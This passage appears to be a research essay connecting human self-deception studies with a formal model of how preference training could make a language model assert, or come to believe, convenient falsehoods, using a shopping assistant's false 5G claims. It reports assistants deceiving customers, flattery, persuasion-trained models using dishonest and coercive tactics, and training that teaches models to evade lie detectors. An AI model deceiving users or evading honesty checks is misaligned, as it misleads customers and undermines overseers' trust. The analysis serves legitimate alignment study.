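- **Strength of the case.** They estimated the chance that the side proposing the motion would win most of the other debates on it. Leaving out their own debate meant that confidence in their own skill should not affect the answer.
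- **Donations.** They divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, such as a campaign for free movement.

At the start of the tournament, the two sides had the same average beliefs about the facts. After the 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7.2 percentage points apart, each leaning towards the facts that suited its case. They were also 5.9 points apart on the strength of the case, but their donations did not clearly differ. Debaters whose politics favoured a motion were 4.6 points more inclined to accept convenient facts than those whose politics did not. Random assignment to a side therefore affected factual beliefs more than political leaning did, although most of these debaters leaned left, which limits the comparison.

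Hearing the other side for an hour did little to close the gap. In the online competitions, debaters could list an average of 3.5 arguments for the opposing side after the debate, up from 2.8 before it, so they had been listening. But the gap on facts narrowed to 5.1 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and the gap on the strength of the case was 7.9 points. There was also a small difference in donations.

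The debaters could win money for accurate answers. If $r$ is the percentage that a debater reports, and $R$ is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, the chance of winning the prize is

$$w = 1 - \left(R - \frac{r}{100}\right)^2$$

Under this rule, debaters have the best average chance of winning the prize when they report honestly, and misreporting reduces that chance by the square of the exaggeration. A debater who thinks a statement is 50% likely but reports 57% gives up 0.07², or about half a percentage point. The online competitions used prizes of €5 and €50, and the larger prize had no clear effect on the gap. But half a percentage point is worth only about 2 cents with the small prize and 25 cents with the large one, so the lack of a clear effect is weaker evidence of sincerity than the tenfold increase suggests.

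The second day of the online competitions provides better evidence. When debaters no longer had those sides to defend, they again answered the factual questions from before the tournament. The effect was still about 80% as large as it had been straight after the debates, even though repeating the questions would have encouraged people to stick to their original answers. The debaters also don't seem to have been trying to please the researchers. Only 19% guessed roughly what the study was about, and leaving them out did not weaken the results.

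More experienced debaters were less biased about facts but equally biased about the strength of their case. The gap on facts was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median years of practice and 10 points among the rest. Adjudicators at the online competitions, asked to predict the effect, expected a gap of 10.5 points on facts. The actual gap there was 7.8 points, so the debating community evidently has this bias despite knowing about it.

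| Study | What varied at random | Private measure | Average difference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwardmann and van der Weele | News of a coming interview | Chance of being in the top two | 4.2 and 6.4 points in two experiments | 0.31 (combined) |
| Soldà and colleagues, online | Essay before or after the estimate | Number of correct answers | 0.65 answers | 0.11 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Side in the debate | Convenient facts | 7.2 points | 0.26 |
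| | | Strength of the case | 5.9 points | 0.23 |
| | | Donations | 0.1 of a step on a nine-step scale | 0.05 |

These effects are much smaller than those in older studies. Schwardmann and colleagues calculated an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations across seven laboratory studies, nearly five times the average of their own three measures. They suggest that journals may have favoured striking results and that laboratory researchers may have picked tasks that left a lot of room for bias. The effect does vary by topic. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average, and on a few other motions there was none.

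### Whether the belief makes people more persuasive

There is less evidence for the second prediction. In *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (2014), Shakti Lamba and Vivek Nityananda asked roughly 70 students, after the first day of a course, to predict their own marks and their tutorial classmates' marks. Students who overrated themselves tended to be overrated by their classmates, and the pattern was similar six weeks later.

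This was a correlation, and Schwardmann and van der Weele point out that the causation could run either way. Students may become confident because others admire them, or a trait such as extraversion may produce both the confidence and the admiration. Measuring against the final mark adds another problem, because a capable student who has a bad day in the exam will look both overconfident and overrated, even if everyone's prediction was reasonable. Comparing the predictions directly with each other avoids this problem but not the first two.

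Schwardmann and van der Weele dealt with these problems by shifting confidence at random. Before the interviews, a computer drew one of 20 balls and showed it to each contestant. For someone in the top two, 15 of the balls were black and 5 red, and for everyone else the proportions were reversed. Contestants knew this, so a black ball was good news. Among people with the same result, some got good news and others bad news by luck. Each contestant then told the interviewer, in a single sentence, the probability that they had been in the top two. The interviewers could earn money by judging correctly.

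Contestants with a black ball received ratings 5.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than equally successful contestants with a red one. Schwardmann and van der Weele estimate that each extra point of private confidence raised the rating by 0.32 points. Much of this effect remained when they compared contestants who had stated the same number. This supports Trivers's view that sincere confidence shows in a person's manner, and counts against the idea that bluffing works just as well.

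These contestants had received real evidence about their performance rather than persuading themselves, and good news may also have improved their mood. If confidence from self-persuasion works equally well, the 4 to 6 points that people gained from expecting an interview would raise their ratings by only about 1.3 to 2 points. Schwardmann and van der Weele also trained some interviewers to spot signs of lying, which would have tested the theory more directly, but very few contestants in those sessions drew a misleading ball, so the results are hard to interpret.

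In the online experiment by Soldà and colleagues, reviewers guessed scores about half an answer higher for people who wrote the essay first. Across the online and laboratory participants who chose their own feedback, they estimate that each extra answer a participant believed they had got right raised the reviewers' guess by 0.63 answers. The estimate assumes that the order of the tasks affected the essays only through confidence, which they acknowledge is restrictive. That assumption seems doubtful, because the accuracy-first group had just been checking their mistakes and so had less to boast about.

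At the debating competitions, speakers scored slightly higher when the side they drew matched what they had believed at the start. The difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Schwardmann and colleagues call it only indicative. Perhaps skilled debaters can argue well for almost anything, and belief has more effect on how well ordinary people argue.

### Arguing against one's own view

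Psychologists studied self-persuasion long before anyone tested Trivers's theory. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs on a board. They then paid some of the students $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards the students rated how enjoyable the tasks were, from −5 to 5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had told no lie, −0.05 among those paid $20, and 1.35 among those paid $1.

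Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts or of acting against what one thinks. Someone paid $20 has an obvious reason to lie, but someone paid $1 does not, and can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the tasks were quite interesting. If people deceived themselves simply because persuasion was rewarded, we would expect the larger payment to have the larger effect. But there were only 20 students in each group, and they had no incentive to rate the tasks accurately.

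Later researchers usually varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their pay. They asked participants to write an essay against their own opinion and reminded only some of them that taking part was voluntary. According to the theory, those who feel they chose to write the essay should change their opinion more. In a 1983 experiment with ten people in each group, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations.

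Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran an improved version of that experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. The reminder about choice made no significant difference, but people who wrote against their own opinion ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote about something neutral.

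A defender of dissonance theory could answer that a polite reminder gives people little feeling of choice, but with this many participants, an effect similar to the original should have appeared anyway. The results still support the simpler finding that arguing for a position makes people more favourable to it. Dissonance could contribute to this, but so could the arguments people think of while writing, or a wish to give answers that match the essay.

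### The limits of wanting to believe

The debaters' 7-point shift was much smaller than we would expect if people could believe whatever was useful. The psychologist Ziva Kunda offered a possible reason in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of earlier experiments. She argued that people who want a particular conclusion still try to be reasonable. They search their memory for support and choose ways of weighing evidence that favour the conclusion, but they accept it only if they can build a case that they think would convince a neutral observer. They feel objective because they don't notice that their search was biased.

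*How Do Incentives Lead to Deception in Advisor–Client Interactions?* summarises a set of studies by Kunda and colleagues in which some participants learned that introversion leads to academic success, and others that extraversion does. Participants then described themselves as having more of the trait linked to success, and they recalled more examples of behaving that way and recalled them faster. Kunda stressed that participants' existing knowledge limited the change. Extraverts who learned that introversion was desirable described themselves as less extraverted, but did not come to see themselves as introverts.

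Kunda's account predicts that convenient beliefs will last longest where the evidence is vague. Some support comes from experiments in which people do well on a test because they can see the answers, then overestimate how they will do without them. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (2015) found that the overestimates faded only after repeated tests had shown people their real ability. *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception* (2025) found that when no money was involved, ambiguous negative feedback removed the self-deception by the third test. When there was a monetary reward, only clear feedback removed it.

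### Telling bias from different starting beliefs

Two people can read the same evidence and still disagree without either being biased. Under Bayes' rule, the odds someone gives a claim after seeing evidence should equal their earlier odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. A reader who starts at 20% should move to 43%, and one who starts at 80% should move to 92%. Readers may also differ in how far they trust the source. If you have good grounds for thinking a claim false, a report that supports it gives you some reason to doubt the report's author.

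James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this argument about climate change in 2019. People who reject evidence of warming may be protecting a political identity, or they may be trying to be accurate but trusting different sources. The two explanations often predict the same answers. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2020) identified a related weakness in many experiments on political bias. Researchers typically assign people at random to see evidence that either favors or goes against their party, and find that they rate the favorable evidence more highly. But party itself isn't randomly assigned, and people in different parties have different prior beliefs as well as different wishes, so either could explain the ratings.

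Michael Thaler found a way round this in *The Fake News Effect* (2024). He first asked people for the number that they thought the true answer to a factual question was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the answer was higher, or that it was lower. It came either from a source that always told the truth or from one that always said the opposite, and they had to judge which. For someone who sees both directions as equally likely, each source would send the message "higher" half the time, so

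$$\frac{P(\text{truthful}\mid\text{"higher"})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{"higher"})}=\frac{P(\text{truthful})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{0.5}{0.5}$$

The message should therefore leave trust in the source unchanged, whatever the person already believed about the subject. Thaler found that people trusted the source more when its message suited their politics. If people reported their midpoints accurately, different starting beliefs can't easily explain that result.

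Another solution is to assign the motive at random. Castagnetti and Schmacker (2019), in *Protecting the Ego*, asked people to judge whether they were in the top half of a ranking, which depended on an IQ test for some and a randomly drawn number for others. Everyone received the same kind of noisy feedback, but only the first group had their self-image at stake. The debating study also assigns the motive at random, so the two sides start with the same beliefs on average. Because the draw is public, nobody can take their side as a hint about which case is stronger, whereas participants in a laboratory might suspect that the experimenter gave them a position because it was right.

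In 1995, Linda Babcock and colleagues ran one of the seven laboratory studies in Schwardmann and colleagues' comparison, varying when people learned their side. Participants read the materials for an imaginary trial and then negotiated a settlement in pairs, each representing one party. Those who knew their side before reading disagreed more about what a judge would award than those who found out afterwards. Both groups had the same facts and interests when they answered, so the difference must have arisen while they were reading. A 2019 replication found the same effect at about half the size.

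None of these designs shows that people change their beliefs *in order to* persuade. The debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on the strength of the case. Someone who spends 15 minutes collecting arguments for one side, and then forgets how one-sided the search was, will become too confident without any hidden purpose. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier doubts that "self-deception" is the right term. He and Dan Sperber have argued that such self-persuasion is a by-product of reasoning that evolved for arguing with others.

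Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. Some participants could earn money by writing messages that persuaded other people to support or oppose a social policy, and others by summarising the arguments on one side. Both tasks direct attention to one side's arguments, but only the first gives people a reason to deceive themselves in order to persuade others. If that reason matters, the first group's beliefs should move further. Zhang and Rand gave their conclusion in the title of the published article, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025).

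Their explanation could apply to anything that learns from the arguments it produces, possibly including a language model. It fits the essay experiments well and probably explains much of what happened to the debaters. It is less able to explain why the people in Munich became more confident after merely hearing that they would have to convince someone.

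## Why rewarding statements could change beliefs, and when it should not

In Zhang and Rand's account of self-persuasion, people who gather arguments for one side come to believe it more, without any hidden purpose. A language model could acquire convenient beliefs in a similarly unplanned way. Preference training makes a model more likely to make certain statements. In the text the model first learned from, people who make those statements mostly believe them, so training the model to talk like those people may also make it think like them.

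Whether rewarding a statement should change a model's beliefs depends on the claim and on who usually makes it. We can work this out for simple cases from the formula for the preference training objective.

### What the training aims at

A model trained only to earn a high reward would end up giving the same top-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. RLHF therefore usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$, training tries to maximise

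$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. It is the average of $\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the new model's responses. $\beta$ sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence.

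The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes, is short. Solving this equation for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

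The first term is the same for every model. The divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so no model can do better than $\pi^*$.

The ideal result of training multiplies each original probability by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose that before training, the shopping assistant falsely says that a phone has 5G in 10% of conversations and tells the truth in the other 90%. If the factor for the false claim is ten times the factor for the truth, the relative weights become 1.0 and 0.9, and the assistant makes the false claim 53% of the time. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward advantage of only 0.23 produces this tenfold difference.

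Korbak and colleagues note that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. But the reward is evidence only in a mathematical sense. Customers who can't see the feature table don't know whether the phone has 5G, so their ratings only show what they like. The formula still revises the model as if those ratings were evidence about the world.

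Real training only approximates this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account does not explain some experimental regularities, such as reward growing roughly with the square root of the divergence. The formula therefore predicts the direction of training better than its end point.

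### Belief as a hidden property of the speaker

The formula describes only text, so to apply it to beliefs we need an account of how a model's text relates to what the model treats as true. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes the training text as the work of people whose beliefs and desires shaped what they wrote. A model never observes those beliefs, but inferring them helps it predict how a passage will continue.

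Marks and colleagues extend this idea to later training. In their account, the original model has many hypotheses about what the assistant character is like. Each training example strengthens the hypotheses that predicted the assistant's response and weakens the others. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. Its answers to other questions then read as if they came from the 19th century, and one gave the number of U.S. states as 38. People who used those bird names mostly lived when the country had fewer states.

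The same reasoning applies to a rewarded claim. Let $b$ be 1 if the speaker the model is imitating believes the claim and 0 if not, and let $a$ be 1 if the speaker asserts it. Only $a$ affects the reward. Suppose believers assert the claim with probability $s$, disbelievers assert it with probability $u$, and the reward multiplies the weight of every assertion by $k$. Adding up the weights for each kind of speaker gives

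$$\frac{P^*(b=1)}{P^*(b=0)} = \frac{P(b=1)}{P(b=0)} \times \frac{sk + (1-s)}{uk + (1-u)}$$

The asterisk marks probabilities after training. The ratio of believers to disbelievers rises whenever believers are more likely to assert the claim, even though the reward does not depend on belief.

This is an illustrative model, not a result about real systems, and it makes two assumptions that could be wrong. The first is that, apart from adding weight to the claim, training changes only how often the language model imitates each kind of speaker, and not how each kind talks. The second is that the share of believers among these speakers is the strength of the language model's own belief.

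### Three cases

In all three cases, the reward multiplies the claim's weight by ten, and believers assert the claim 95% of the time. A believer's total weight is therefore 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 = 9.55.

The table doesn't say whether the phone has 5G. A fifth of the speakers the model might imitate believe that it does, and only 5% of the others would say so anyway. Training multiplies the weight of the assertion by 10, which gives each believer a weight of 9.55 and each disbeliever a weight of 0.05 × 10 + 0.95, or 1.45. Multiplying by the original shares gives 1.91 for believers and 1.16 for disbelievers, so belief rises from 0.20 to about 0.62, and most of the additional assertions are sincere.

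**Sales patter.** The claim is now that the phone will "last for years". Again a fifth of speakers believe it, but half of the disbelievers also say it, because sellers tend to. A disbeliever's weight is 5.5, so belief rises only to about 0.30. The assistant makes the claim nearly all the time, and in about 63% of its responses it does so without believing it.

**A feature listed as absent.** The table clearly lists the phone as having no 5G, so only one speaker in a thousand believes it has 5G. As with the missing feature, 5% of disbelievers assert it. Belief rises from 0.001 to about 0.007, while the assistant makes the claim in 35% of its responses, up from 5%, and nearly all of these assertions are insincere.

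| Claim | Belief before | Belief after | Assertions before | Assertions after | Insincere assertions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G, missing from the table | 0.20 | 0.62 | 23% | 75% | 13% |
| Sales patter | 0.20 | 0.30 | 59% | 94% | 63% |
| 5G, listed as absent | 0.001 | 0.007 | 5% | 35% | 34% |

A stronger reward would not remove these differences. As $k$ grows, the factor that multiplies the odds approaches $s/u$, which is 19 for both 5G claims and 1.9 for the sales patter. Even with an unlimited reward, belief would rise only to 0.83 for the missing feature, 0.32 for the patter and 0.02 for the feature listed as absent. In that limit, the assistant always makes the claim, and its belief equals the share of believers among speakers who made the claim before training.

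### Which claims should shift

The calculation predicts that preference training will noticeably change beliefs about claims that are vague or have little evidence for or against them, and hardly change beliefs where the evidence is strong. The reward multiplies the odds of both 5G claims by 6.6, which is enough to make a doubtful claim probable when the evidence is weak, but leaves the claim almost certainly false when the evidence against it is strong. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning predicts something similar about people.

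A test of this prediction has to account for the starting probability. Most experiments would miss a rise from 0.001 to 0.007, although the odds rise by the same factor as they do for the missing feature. Researchers who check only whether the model's answers have changed could conclude that strong evidence fully protects a belief from training, when the training has shifted both beliefs in the same direction.

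The prediction also depends on how reliably a statement indicates belief. Many people praise a friend's poem without liking it, so rewarding a model for praising users' poems should mostly produce insincere praise. People who defend an unpopular theory of history are more likely to believe what they say, so rewarding a model for defending one should affect its beliefs more, provided that the evidence on the theory is unclear. Sellers are known to exaggerate, which suggests that even a shopping assistant's claims about unlisted features may be closer to sales patter.

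Context can make a statement less informative about the speaker. Inoculation prompting, a method Marks and colleagues discuss, relies on this. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broader harm does not appear, because writing it no longer suggests malice. In the illustrative model, an instruction to make a claim would lead disbelievers to make it 95% of the time, as often as believers. The factor would then be 1, so the belief would not change. Telling the assistant during training that it is writing advertising copy should therefore protect its beliefs, though it would not protect customers who trust the copy.

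Marks and colleagues also consider training an otherwise warm and human-like assistant to say that it has no emotions. They predict that the model may come to treat the assistant as a character that has emotions and hides them. If so, the assistant would deny having emotions more often without meaning it, as with sales patter.

### Why the belief might stay the same

The illustrative model assumes that training changes which speakers the language model imitates, but training could instead change how disbelievers talk. For the feature missing from the table, the assistant makes the claim in 75% of responses after training. A model whose belief had stayed at 0.20 could produce the same rate if every believer and about 69% of disbelievers made the claim. If the responses were otherwise identical, the reward and the penalty for diverging from the original model would also be identical. The training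 objective would then favour neither explanation, and the result would depend on which change was easier to make in the network.

Changing what a model says may be easier than changing what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says that ordinary fine-tuning on example answers is about shaping a model's actions and not its beliefs, though it allows for deeper effects in some cases. A model uses what it knows about phones in many kinds of task, and changing that knowledge could disturb all of them. A habit of agreeing with customers could come from a smaller change that applies only when the model is talking to a customer.

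A habit of flattery also covers many claims at once. Suppose a conversation covers five unrelated features missing from the table, and each false claim receives the same tenfold weight. Suppose also that 1% of speakers are flatterers, who make any welcome claim 95% of the time whether or not they believe it, while the rest behave as before. For each feature, a flatterer receives an average weight of 9.55, and the other speakers average 3.07. With one feature, flatterers make up 3% of speakers after training, and average belief in the claim rises to 0.61. With five features, they make up 75%, and average belief in each claim is 0.31. With ten, nearly every speaker is a flatterer, and belief stays at about 0.20. Rewarding a wide range of convenient claims should therefore favour flattery over false belief.

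But this result depends on treating the five beliefs as unrelated. Some speakers may be optimists who think that phones usually have whatever customers want. They would gain almost as much weight as the flatterers, and all five of their beliefs would be false. Training on varied claims could produce either a general habit of flattery or general optimism, depending partly on which kind of speaker was more common in the original text.

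Sturgeon and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's output can change a lot without much change in what the model represents as true. They fine-tuned models to talk like historical figures. When the prompt named the figure, the models identified themselves as that person 98% of the time, but the probe scores for the figure's false beliefs barely moved. The prompt may have helped keep output and belief separate, since a model can talk like Darwin by playing him, without adopting his beliefs.

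They also tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour had made the models harmful in many other situations. On the probe's scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in the Llama version, compared with 0.05 for the historical figures' beliefs. Across a broader set of test statements, that version defended 56% when challenged and reasoned from 82% in later questions. These models were not trained on customer ratings, but the results suggest that training can change what a model treats as true well beyond the training examples.

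Beliefs may also stay the same because developers train models on other tasks that reward accuracy. If those tasks use the same knowledge as the sales conversation, they should move a false belief back towards the truth. Suppose training includes a quiz question whose right answer is that the phone lacks 5G. Disbelievers give that answer 95% of the time and believers 5%, and the correct answer gets a tenfold weight. The quiz then favours disbelievers exactly as much as the sales reward favours believers, so belief returns to 0.20.

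However, the assistant still makes the false claim in about 48% of sales conversations, up from 23% originally. Insincere assertions make up about 28% of responses, roughly twice the share without the quiz. Accuracy training can therefore protect a model's beliefs but leave it more likely to say things it doesn't believe.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination of this kind. Small models were trained to play prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey and rewarded for how far they moved a simulated juror towards conviction. In one version, added training on whether statements about the case were true restored the models' ability to recognise fabricated claims, which persuasion training alone had weakened. But it hardly reduced their use of dishonest and coercive tactics. A model can therefore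 recognise that a claim is false and still make it if doing so earns a reward.

How much accuracy training protects a model's beliefs depends on what the training covers. Developers can check the answer to a sum or run a program to see whether it works, but they have few such tests for whether a customer's business plan is good. A model might also learn to distinguish quizzes from sales conversations and use different assumptions in each. Training on quizzes would then not protect the beliefs it uses in sales conversations.

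### Optimism in planning by inference

A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, even without speakers. In control as inference, a planner assumes that it will succeed and works out which actions would make success likely. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows that this works well when the outcome of each action is certain. When outcomes depend on chance, assuming success also changes how likely the planner thinks each outcome is.

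Suppose the shop has to choose between two suppliers. The reliable one always delivers but charges more, so choosing it is worth −4. The cheap one has a 10% chance of delivering on time, which is worth 0, and a 90% chance of failing, which is worth −10. On average the cheap supplier is worth −9, so the shop should choose the reliable one.

In Levine's framework, an outcome worth $v$ counts as a success with probability $e^v$. The reliable supplier therefore has a 1.8% chance of success, and the cheap supplier has about a 10% chance, nearly all of it from cases where the delivery arrives on time. A planner that assumes success prefers the cheap supplier, and then treats an on-time delivery as 99.96% likely when the true chance is 10%.

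Levine's remedy holds the probabilities of the world fixed and lets inference change only the actions. The planner then compares −9 with −4 and chooses correctly. This requires a clear division between what the planner controls and what it does not.

In preference training, what the assistant says corresponds to the action, and whether the phone has 5G corresponds to the part of the world that should stay fixed. A language model's weights are not marked as storing knowledge or controlling how it speaks, so training can change both, as the planner changes both its actions and its expectations. In the illustrative model, Levine's remedy would hold the share of believers at 0.20 and change only how often each kind of speaker makes the claim.

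Ordinary reinforcement learning corrects mistakes that preference training may not. A system that actually orders from the cheap supplier will receive −10 nine times out of ten, and further training will correct its choices. But a shopping assistant whose customers cannot see the feature table gets the same rating whether or not the phone has 5G, so it cannot discover its mistake from the reward.

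Some human self-deception may come from the same kind of error. The essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* describes someone who is playing a computer game at 10 pm and decides that going to bed late won't be so bad. Trivers's theory doesn't readily explain this belief, because nobody else needs persuading. A reader suggested in a comment that the brain plans by something like inference and sometimes misjudges what it can control. Here, it would treat the chance of being tired after staying up as something it can influence, and lower its estimate of that chance to fit the plan. The reader offers this only as a loose hypothesis, but it would explain why people also deceive themselves in private.

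### Trivers's premises in model training

So far the false belief has been a side effect of rewarding a statement. In Trivers's theory, a false belief is useful because it helps a person deceive others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies this theory to a hypothetical case in which developers can inspect an AI system's beliefs and ensure that it reports them honestly. A system that sincerely believed a dangerous plan was safe would pass this check, and competition between systems might favour such mistakes. Some of Trivers's premises do not carry over to preference training, which limits how far the argument applies there.

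The premise that deceit is rewarded is often true. Liang and colleagues found that assistants in the simulated marketplace made far more false claims after training on the preferences of customers who couldn't check the table. The premise is false where raters know the answer or can look it up.

The premise that listeners become better at detecting deceit is weaker. In evolution, deceivers and listeners both adapt over generations, but in a typical round of RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the language model changes. Developers can collect new ratings and train another reward model, but ratings from people who still can't see the table will contain the same mistakes.

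The premises about signs of lying mostly do not hold in preference training. A human listener may notice a liar's nerves or effort, but an ordinary rater sees only text and cannot tell whether it matches what the model believes. An assistant that disbelieves a claim might defend it less consistently, and raters might notice the contradictions. But training can reward consistent wording directly, without changing the belief.

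Preference training also lacks leniency towards sincere mistakes. A rater who discovers that the phone has no 5G will probably mark the answer down whatever the assistant believed. *Truthful AI* (2021) similarly proposes penalising an AI system for a false statement if the system could feasibly have recognised that the statement was likely to be false, regardless of why the system made it.

In the payoff inequality for human speakers, self-deception has a higher payoff than lying because it is harder to detect and people punish it less. Ordinary preference training provides neither advantage, so it puts little pressure on a model to believe a false claim rather than only assert it. Any change in belief is more likely to be a side effect.

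Rewarding statements could change a model's beliefs if developers also penalise lies that a detector finds in its activations. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that such training can make models more honest or teach them to evade the detector, depending on how it is done. A model that sincerely believed its false statements would also avoid the penalty. *Truthful AI* warns that training could unintentionally encourage such beliefs if it rewarded both honesty and false statements.

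The sales patter example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a perfect detector recognises every insincere assertion and cancels its reward, so that insincere assertions keep their original weight while sincere ones still get a tenfold weight. Belief then rises from 0.20 to about 0.70, compared with 0.30 without the detector. The detector also cuts insincere assertions from 63% of responses to 15%, so the assistant looks much more honest, largely because it now believes what it says.

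Checking the claims against the facts would have the opposite effect. If the phone will not last, and a judge who knows this reduces the weight of the claim to a tenth, belief falls from 0.20 to about 0.06. Penalizing statements the speaker disbelieves discourages only lying, but penalizing false statements also discourages false belief.

### Who bears the cost of a false belief

In Trivers's argument, a false belief harms the person who holds it, which creates selection pressure to keep beliefs accurate.

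When a model holds the false belief, other people usually suffer the consequences. The customer takes home the wrong phone, and the warehouse bundles it with a useless 5G plan. Neither outcome changes the model's weights unless someone turns it into training data. Training discourages a false belief only if the belief lowers the model's reward on other tasks or changes its text in ways that incur a penalty. If no task tests the belief and the changes don't appear in the text that the penalty covers, training barely discourages it.

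The voter in Daniel Williams's account also loses almost nothing by being wrong, but gains friends by holding the convenient opinion. An assistant trained on ordinary ratings gains nothing by believing what it says. If it also loses nothing by being wrong, false beliefs that arise as side effects of training can persist, because a pressure that would correct them is missing. The missing penalty does not push the model towards those beliefs in the first place.

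Developers do bear some of the consequences. A shop that receives many returned phones may complain or change supplier, and the developer can then retrain the assistant or withdraw it. This corrects the assistant more slowly and less precisely than marking a quiz answer wrong. The shop may know that returns have increased without knowing that the assistant has a mistaken expectation about unlisted features, and higher sales could hide the problem for some time.

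*Truthful AI* describes how a developer could also exploit this separation by giving a system false beliefs and using it where they mislead customers but rarely interfere with the system's own work. If developers could alter beliefs on demand, the assistant might believe the false 5G claim while talking to a customer and return to the truth when ordering stock. A person who deceives themselves but still stores the truth risks revealing it, whereas an assistant with switchable beliefs could be sincere in each conversation and still avoid most of the mistakes that make self-deception harmful to people.

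Developers can include the warehouse task in training and reward the assistant for bundling the right plan, so that false beliefs lower its reward. The correct answer comes from the table if it lists the feature, and otherwise from testing the phone. But a claim such as "this phone will suit you" may have no agreed answer to train on. The original evidence is also weakest for such claims, so the illustrative model predicts that beliefs will shift most where accuracy training is hardest to provide.

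## Measurements of belief before and after preference training

To test that prediction, researchers have to measure a model's beliefs before and after preference training, separately from what it tells customers. Liang and colleagues came closest in *Machine Bullshit*, using the simulated marketplace that the shopping-assistant example is based on. Most other evidence comes from studies that used different kinds of training or measured something other than belief.

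### The marketplace experiment

The experiment used two small models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, each before and after preference training. The training came from the earlier marketplace paper, in which Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons from a simulated customer who couldn't see the table of product features.

Each of the 1,200 test scenarios offers three products, such as televisions or vacuum cleaners, with eight features apiece. The customer asks for one feature. Liang and colleagues made three versions of every scenario by changing the table's entry for the cheapest product, so that it listed the feature as present or absent, or left it unspecified. They chose the cheapest product because an honest "no" about it would disappoint the customer most. Another language model then classified each reply's claim about the feature as positive, negative or uncertain.

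| Entry in the table | Llama-3-8b: positive claims before | After | Llama-2-7b: positive claims before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

In one scenario, a customer wants a microwave with a quick-start button, and the table doesn't specify whether the cheapest one has it. Before training, the assistant said this was unclear and recommended a more expensive model that had the button. After training, it said all three models had the button and recommended the cheapest.

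Two summary measures changed along with the claims. Cramér's V measures the association between the table's entry and the assistant's claim, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). For Llama-3-8b it fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The Bullshit Index, which compares claims with the model's measured beliefs instead of with the table, rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The index is 1 minus the size of this correlation:

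$$r_{pb} = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief in the statements the assistant claims are true, $\mu_0$ is the average belief in those it claims are false, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of claims that are positive.

### Why the result suggests a loss of commitment to truth

Liang and colleagues found that after training, the assistant made positive claims about a product's features much more often, even when its answer to a multiple-choice belief question gave the feature a low probability. They concluded that the model had mostly kept track of the truth but had become less committed to reporting it. If training had confused the model about the products, its answers to direct questions about them should have become wrong in the same way as its sales talk.

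The main worry about multiple-choice measures is that the model may have a general habit of saying yes about product features. That habit would have hidden the gap between what the model believes and what it claims. The gap still appeared, which makes the conclusion more convincing.

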